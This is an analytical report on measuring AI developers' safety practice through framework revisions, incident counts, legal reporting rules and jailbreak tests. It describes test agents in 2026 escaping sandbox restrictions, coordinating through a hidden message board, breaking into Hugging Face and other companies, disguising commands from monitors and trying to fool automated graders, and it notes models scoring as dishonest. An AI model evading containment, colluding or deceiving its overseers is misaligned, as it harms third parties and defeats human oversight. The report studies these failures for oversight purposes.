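Even if every change were coded correctly, a count of changes would be weak evidence about safety practice, because it gives each change the same weight. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. This counts as one weakening, and so does the end of Anthropic's promise to pause training. A company could loosen nine minor procedures, greatly strengthen its most important safeguard, and have 90% of its changes recorded as weakenings.

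Some weakenings also reflect what a company has learned. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped some fixed testing requirements, such as spending 1% of a model's compute on drawing out its hidden abilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Zhu's rules count a loss of specificity as a weakening even if the tests improve.

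The timing of a change to a safety policy can help a reader judge whether the company learned something or just found the old requirement inconvenient. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a set of safeguards for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the same month it put these safeguards into effect, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that the threats didn't depend much on employees stealing a model, which may be right. But a company that relaxes a requirement just as it takes effect already knows how hard full compliance would be, so the change deserves more suspicion than it would have a year earlier.

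Some evidence suggests that the wording of a framework affects a company's safety work. Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also says the policy led a large and growing organisation to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. If strict wording had these effects, looser wording may reduce the pressure to do such work.

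Strict commitments can also distort risk assessments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Staff have a strong reason not to find a system dangerous if that finding would force their company to stop while its competitors continue. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His argument still implies that a looser policy could produce more honest risk assessments, and a count of weakened commitments would not capture that improvement.

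### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to keep them safe under its own rules. The October 2024 version replaced the sentence making this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. The pledge had therefore begun to loosen sixteen months before the version that drew news coverage. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the October 2024 revision.

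Much of it survived, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 ended this commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise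 applies when several companies are close in capability and some are careless, which is arguably when a commitment to stop would matter most.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the unclear results weakened its case.

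Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has said that the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported. This would be a good reason to make a pause depend on what competitors do. It is a weaker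 reason for the particular conditions in the new policy, because Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions apply. It also acknowledges that no company has yet paused while the rest raced on.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. Both positions have some merit. A company that reserves the right to change a promise doesn't break it by using that right. But the old policy was valuable to outsiders mainly because it was supposed to hold when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before that could happen. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies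 would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Anthropic replaced the hard commitments in part with nonbinding goals that it publishes and tracks. One was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that matched everything outside participants in its bug bounties could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties it had run since April. This is closer to a measure of work done than most framework text, although Anthropic assessed its own success. The page also keeps the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed, so readers can check whether it made them easier.

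The new version also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and required outside review of them in some circumstances. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened the review process by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, strengthened the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a report, but weakened it by requiring the company to show the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

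#### The research threshold

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

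Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again on July 8. The second revision excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level or slows because of other factors. A reader might have counted such cases under the earlier text. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing acceleration, which such cases might never lead to.

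Anthropic may already have been close to the threshold at the time of the revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, from figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

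On November 10 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for heavier monitoring of AI development inside the company, ambitious security research and externally reviewed risk reports. It doesn't require a pause unless one of the two conditions about competitors also applies. This fits Karnofsky's argument, since the company declared a threshold met when doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. However, one case can't show what it would have declared under the old rules.

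Critics were not reassured, and on November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

#### Delays without a commitment

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it dropped the pledge. In September 2026 it paused some training and evaluations after detecting unauthorised actions by its AI agents, and OpenAI had paused work in August over critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief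 executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

These delays are some evidence that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after adopting version 3.0. Version 3.1, in April, had added a statement that the company might pause even where its formal commitments didn't apply. But outsiders can check much less about a voluntary delay. Under the old policy, they could ask whether a model required certain safeguards and whether those safeguards were in place before training continued. Now Anthropic decides when a delay begins, how long it lasts and what counts as enough progress to end it. There is no published requirement for judging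 whether six weeks is generous or far too short.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous stretch safely. He describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. If it does, a later version of the policy could restore some of what version 3.0 removed, and a revision history would show the change.

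### Pause pledges at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their safeguards to their competitors' conduct before Anthropic did so in its version 3.0. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, lets the company base release decisions partly on how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Both provisions make it less likely that a company will have to hold back a model when a rival has not. Critics who fear that Anthropic's retreat will give others an excuse should take into account that two of its main rivals had already moved in this direction.

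Meta changed its rule in April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic did. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model that posed a "high" risk. The new one allows release if Meta has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu codes this as a weakening, but also as a mixed change, because Meta now asks for strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. The old framework also called for measures to reduce the risk to moderate, so the practical difference may be smaller than the move from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" suggests. The size of that difference depends on how strictly Meta judges the evidence.

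xAI gave up a numerical limit. Its framework had said that it would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026 the company replaced this with a general promise to apply criteria for acceptable risk to each risk it identified. The original limit was lenient, but an outsider could check it.

### The Midas Project's record of edits and violations

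The nonprofit Midas Project runs a public tracker, the AI Policy Watchtower, that logs edits, including unannounced ones, to AI companies' policies. The group also investigates whether companies have broken their own rules. These investigations get closer to safety practice than comparing policy texts does, because they check a company's actions against its promises.

xAI's honesty limit produced the simplest case. The company adopted the limit in August 2025, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released another model with a score of 49%, just under the limit. The exception for coding models would have been easier to defend if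 the company had written it into the framework before it needed it.

The complaint against OpenAI depends on how to read one sentence in the company's safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project says that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and found no ambiguity. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

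Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean people had used it for seven days before Google published its evaluation. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google failed to test the model.

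The Midas Project accuses Anthropic of changing its rules in a way the law can't address. Just before California's new law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework is legally binding but vague. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, and that it sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the Responsible Scaling Policy can focus on its most important measures, while other documents cover legal requirements that go further or differ.

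Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases are consistent with that, but they can't show how often companies comply or whether compliance is getting better or worse, because the project looks for failures and doesn't count the times a company delayed a release to keep a promise. The cases do show that a violation is easiest to establish when a framework contains a number, as xAI's did. When a company replaces a number with a general phrase, the tracker may record fewer clear violations even if the company's conduct hasn't improved.

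### Legal duties when a framework changes

California's SB 53 came into force on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act doesn't define a material modification. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers trivial compared with the value of these companies.

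In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess their framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, whereas California requires companies to explain only why. The company must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither rule requires a company to identify every changed commitment, so even a sincere, detailed justification can leave readers unable to tell what changed. For example, Microsoft's changelog contains the phrase "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This gives the subject and reason for the change, but readers can't learn from it that a six-month interval became a twelve-month one. Meta's changelog, by contrast, records both the old and new measures for high-risk models, which changed from "Do not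 release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Zhu proposes that the law should require entries like Meta's that list every material change and state its direction. The data offer some support, as companies that published more separate items in their accounts tended to have lower strict rates (rank correlation −0.58), while the length of the account was more weakly correlated (−0.24). But this rests on eight revisions, and the relationship nearly vanishes (−0.13) once the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. A better argument is that a complete list would, by definition, leave no material change unmentioned.

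A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also meet the proposed duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to version 3.1 to see what the redline added. Anthropic described this revision as mostly clarification, but it made five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, while the company's prose accounts failed to fully identify two of them. Readers of the redline still had to separate the material changes from minor rewording and work out whether two of them strengthened or weakened the policy. A company could hide a serious weakening in a redline by making hundreds of small edits around it.

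The rules also apply only to the document that a company uses to comply. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog that describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against the earlier texts. A rule that requires companies to list changes would therefore also need to require them to keep old versions available. In Europe, the AI Office could start computing silent revision rates without either requirement, because it already receives every update from the companies that signed the code.

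## Incident counts and incident rates

A company can rewrite a promise without changing its work, but a serious incident usually means that a safeguard failed or was missing. Outsiders could therefore learn things about safety practice from a change in how often these incidents happen that they couldn't learn from company policies. Public incident counts are hard to use this way because most entries have little to do with how frontier developers run their safety work, and the relevant incidents are so few that chance alone can double or halve their number from one year to the next.

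### The main public series

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to justify an entry. The widely quoted rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 comes from this database, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI considers the database's records better than those of automated systems, but warns that the database favours English-language media and high-profile cases.

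Yearly totals keep changing after publication because editors add old incidents as they find them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. More than a third are dated before 2026, including 41 from 2025. If the yearly totals count incidents by the date they occurred, this batch raised the 2025 total by about 11% after Stanford HAI had published it.

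The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Its numbers are much larger, with 435 incidents in January 2026. By early December, it held about 19,565 entries, all classified by software. These include hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard entry from December 2 covers interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

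An automated system can also enter the same event twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) appear to describe the same intrusion. The first entry reports that no damage occurred, while the second classifies the event as harm to property.

The OECD also looks at shares of news coverage, which partly corrects for the general growth of AI news. On that measure incidents have declined, though they seem to get more attention than before. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. But a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, if journalists become even more interested in something else.

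MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity of harm, so it isn't an independent count. It lets users see whether serious incidents are growing faster than minor ones. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least that well, so the main weakness is disagreement among people about how severe an incident is, not the software. A modest trend in severity may reflect only that disagreement.

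METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. METR took 18 of them from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. Of the public cases, METR included only those that a company had described in enough detail, so the count partly reflects how much Anthropic publishes, and a company could lower its count by writing shorter system cards. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

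### The share that concerns frontier developers

Little of this material seems to concern frontier developers' own practice. Judging by their titles, only two of the 148 entries in the database's batch from May to July 2026 are about a developer's own tests. In one, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model posted details of an exploit on public websites. Two entries about Meta arguably belong with them. In one, an internal AI agent gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees, and in the other a support bot helped people take over Instagram accounts. These entries make up about 1% of the batch without the Meta cases and 3% with them.

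About 20 more titles name a frontier developer's product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, in connection with false legal citations, scams, violence or suicide. Some of these raise serious questions about safeguards, such as whether OpenAI should have intervened in one user's conversations before that user died. Including all of them raises the share to only about 16%. Most of the remaining titles concern deepfake fraud, political videos, robotaxis and lawyers who relied on chatbots.

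Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that nobody knows who made the AI involved in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam circulates on Facebook, for example, news reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used.

The total could therefore rise by half without any change at the frontier developers. A dangerous decline at one of them might add two or three entries, which nobody would notice in a total of several hundred.

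### More use, more reporting and broader definitions

Even a count limited to frontier developers can rise when their practice stays the same. The numbers in the next three examples are illustrative.

If a developer's agents have a constant rate of one serious incident per million tasks, growth from 10 million tasks a year to 30 million will raise the annual count from 10 incidents to 30. Few public data series include the denominator needed to correct for this. A survey by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey provides a limited one, the number of organisations surveyed, because it asks each whether it had any AI incidents. Stanford HAI reports that 8% did in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey measures incidents per organisation rather than per use, and it covers businesses in general, not frontier developers.

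Suppose that 100 incidents happen in each of two years, and that journalists and companies report 20 of the first year's incidents and 35 of the second's. The count rises by 75% even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that greater media scrutiny accounts for part of the database's growth. The editors' own interests also affect it. In spring 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through older local coverage. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. The database had added 109 entries in the previous three months, so Kosovo accounts for more than a third of the increase.

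Incident counts depend just as much on definitions. If 40 events cause harm each year and another 60 nearly do, a database that records only harm in its first year and adds near misses in its second will list 40 incidents, then 100. Definitions can also change gradually or unintentionally. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the AI Incident Database, which he founded, still constantly refines its criteria after eight years.

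These effects multiply, so if all three happened at once, the count would rise about thirteenfold (3 × 1.75 × 2.5) without any decline in safety practice. They can also lower the count, since a company that stops looking for incidents will report fewer of them.

### Small numbers and zero counts

A developer's count of serious incidents can double from one year to the next by chance, even if its safety practice hasn't changed. Suppose it has four incidents in one year and eight in the next, with the same amount of activity in both. If the underlying rate is constant and the incidents are independent, each of the twelve was equally likely to fall in either year. The probability that eight or more fall in the second year is then 794 in 4,096, or about 19%.

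A doubling is stronger evidence of a real increase when the counts are larger. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of a rise at least as large would be about 8% for a rise from 8 to 16, and about 3% for a rise from 12 to 24.

If use of the developer's models tripled between the two years, the incident rate fell by a third, from 4 per unit of use to 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. This would be weak evidence of improvement. If the rate were constant, each of the twelve incidents would have a three-in-four chance of falling in the busier year, and eight or fewer would do so about 35% of the time. Whether the two counts suggest decay or improvement therefore depends on how much the models were used, and in either case the difference could be due to chance.

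A count of zero also only puts an upper limit on the incident rate. If an incident has the same small probability *p* in each of *n* independent test runs, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So *n* clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

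After 1,000 clean runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about 300 incidents. A developer would need three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million. Likewise, a year without a serious incident is compatible with an average of up to three a year.

The rule assumes that the developer would have noticed any incident. If its search catches only half of incidents, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A company that has never searched its records can't use the rule, because it doesn't know how many of its runs were clean.

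### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026 four frontier developers, beginning with OpenAI, disclosed that models under test had broken into real outside systems. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it intended to keep the models cut off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got around both restrictions through an internal service for installing software, which many of the test environments shared. They entered an outside system on July 9 and over the next few days broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

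Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led to an investigation, which connected the alert to the breach a day later. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on the shared service, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, the security team rebuilt it. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

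The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to find out how an automated grader would score them so they could fool it.

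Their investigation was about the models, and readers can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's safety practice was improving or decaying. It mostly covered July 7 to 13. The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The team also had so much text to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

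Searching transcripts to count incidents can miss some. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised some of its commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The examples were all small, but if agents get better at this, searches will find fewer incidents even as behaviour gets worse.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on September 9.

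The testing company Irregular was the partner for all four test environments. It had a misunderstanding with Anthropic about whether the models would have internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The Information broke the news of Meta's case on August 5 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed the break-in to other outlets. In a statement to CNN, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to the programmer Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

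The number of incidents here depends on what is counted. The cases involve four developers and about ten outside organisations, but perhaps only two faulty test arrangements, OpenAI's and Irregular's. Counting each agent that took part would give more than 700. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic counts four runs against one company as one incident and gives the number of runs separately. Any of these units could be used to track a trend, but only if everyone used the same one each year.

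It is also debatable which incidents belong in the group. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's own tests. Anthropic explains that the model's internet access was intentional. In late October, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's account, listed as incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, names no model or developer, so the case can't count for or against any company.

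### Worse practice, stronger models or better searching

Better searching explains much of the timing of the disclosures, which all fall between July and September 2026 even though the break-ins go back to January. Without the Hugging Face case, several of these incidents might never have become known, and the count for 2026 would have been lower. Other developers may have similar cases in records they haven't searched.

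The growth in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations may help explain why the incidents happened, which searching does not. Anthropic started with a single set of 40 challenges in February 2025 and has added many more. It therefore had far more chances for something to go wrong in 2026, even if its procedures were as careful as before.

Stronger models are probably another part of the explanation. An open internet connection does no harm if the model never finds it or can't use it. Suppose 1% of test environments have such a connection in each of two years. If models exploit 1% of those connections in the first year and 20% in the second, break-ins become twenty times as frequent, even though the people who build the environments make no more mistakes.

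The two main cases fit this explanation to different degrees. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and pooled their discoveries, which weaker models could hardly have done. Claude relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. But Anthropic says the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so persistence may have mattered more than technical skill.

A company can't treat the strength of its models as bad luck, since it trains them and chooses how to contain them. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environments during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Relative to its models, OpenAI's safeguards had weakened, whether or not anyone had become less careful.

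The evidence of poor practice is strong. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and didn't put them together, and Anthropic ran powerful models in an environment whose connections it hadn't checked. But these incidents don't show that practice is getting worse. To show that, someone would need to know how often OpenAI missed similar alerts in 2025, or how many of Irregular's earlier environments had an open connection, and nobody has published either number.

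A better measure would count faulty environments whether or not a model exploited them. If inspectors checked a random sample of environments each year and the share with open connections fell from 3% to 1%, that would be evidence of better practice, regardless of how capable the models had become. This measure would also produce larger counts, because faults are more common than break-ins.

### Reporting required by law

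All of these disclosures were voluntary or followed press reports. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, arguing that the country couldn't wait for a more consequential incident. California and the European Union already require some reporting, but only of severe events.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

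- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test meant to elicit such behaviour

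A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. By these definitions, most of the 2026 break-ins probably didn't need to be on the state's list. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. OpenAI's case might qualify under the last heading, because agents disguised their commands during a test that was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but someone would still have to decide whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's official count for 2026, one of the most eventful years so far, could therefore be one or zero.

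The reports are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that both developers and members of the public can use. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Unlike the public databases, these summaries will use a definition set by statute, which should stay fairly stable and which every frontier developer has to apply. But nobody will be able to compare two full years until at least 2028, and the numbers may be too small to tell a trend from chance. Aggregation can also hide opposite trends. If one company goes from five incidents to one while another goes from one to five, the total stays at six.

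State officials will see more than the public does. Large developers must also send them summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials could follow one company's assessments from quarter to quarter and notice if it stopped examining a risk. Comparing companies would be harder, since each writes its summaries in its own way.

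In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it:

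| Type of incident | First report due after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European threshold is lower than California's in some respects, and a cyberattack by a model meets it more easily. The AI Office also knows which company sent each report, so it could see whether the same cause recurs at one developer. But it has to protect confidential information, and the act doesn't require an annual public summary like California's.

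Neither system is designed to collect near misses, though aviation regulators learn much of what they know from them. Companies don't volunteer near misses partly because of liability. McGregor points out that a candid written account of a harm is exactly what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, the month after the company's disclosure, which may reinforce this caution. If more companies come to expect subpoenas after they disclose incidents, they could report fewer incidents even if just as many occur.

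McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because companies and regulators already have routines for sharing information about security flaws. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of events, including hazards and failures, and create a way to report them to the federal government. A security rule that covered break-ins during tests would have applied to all four developers in 2026.

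The dates in such reports may be more useful than their number. OpenAI took about ten days to discover that its agents had entered outside systems, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A shorter delay would suggest better monitoring, even if that monitoring also raised the count. Regulators would have to allow for incidents that nobody has found yet, which make recent delays look short. At the start of December 2026, for example, any known incident from November has a delay of a month at most. To compare earlier and later incidents fairly, regulators would have to wait until, say, a year had passed since each one, and count only those that companies had found within that year.

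## Adversarial tests from one model release to the next

Serious incidents are too rare to show much of a trend, but testers can attack a model as often as they like and repeat the attacks on the next release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took about 10 minutes of expert work for the first model and over 7 hours for the second.

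The expert also had to develop a new jailbreak for the second model, whereas the first only required finding and applying a weakness that was already public. AISI says this progress followed new layers of protection at several companies, such as monitors that check conversations in real time, and a greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The comparison is good evidence that companies can make a dangerous kind of misuse much harder within half a year.

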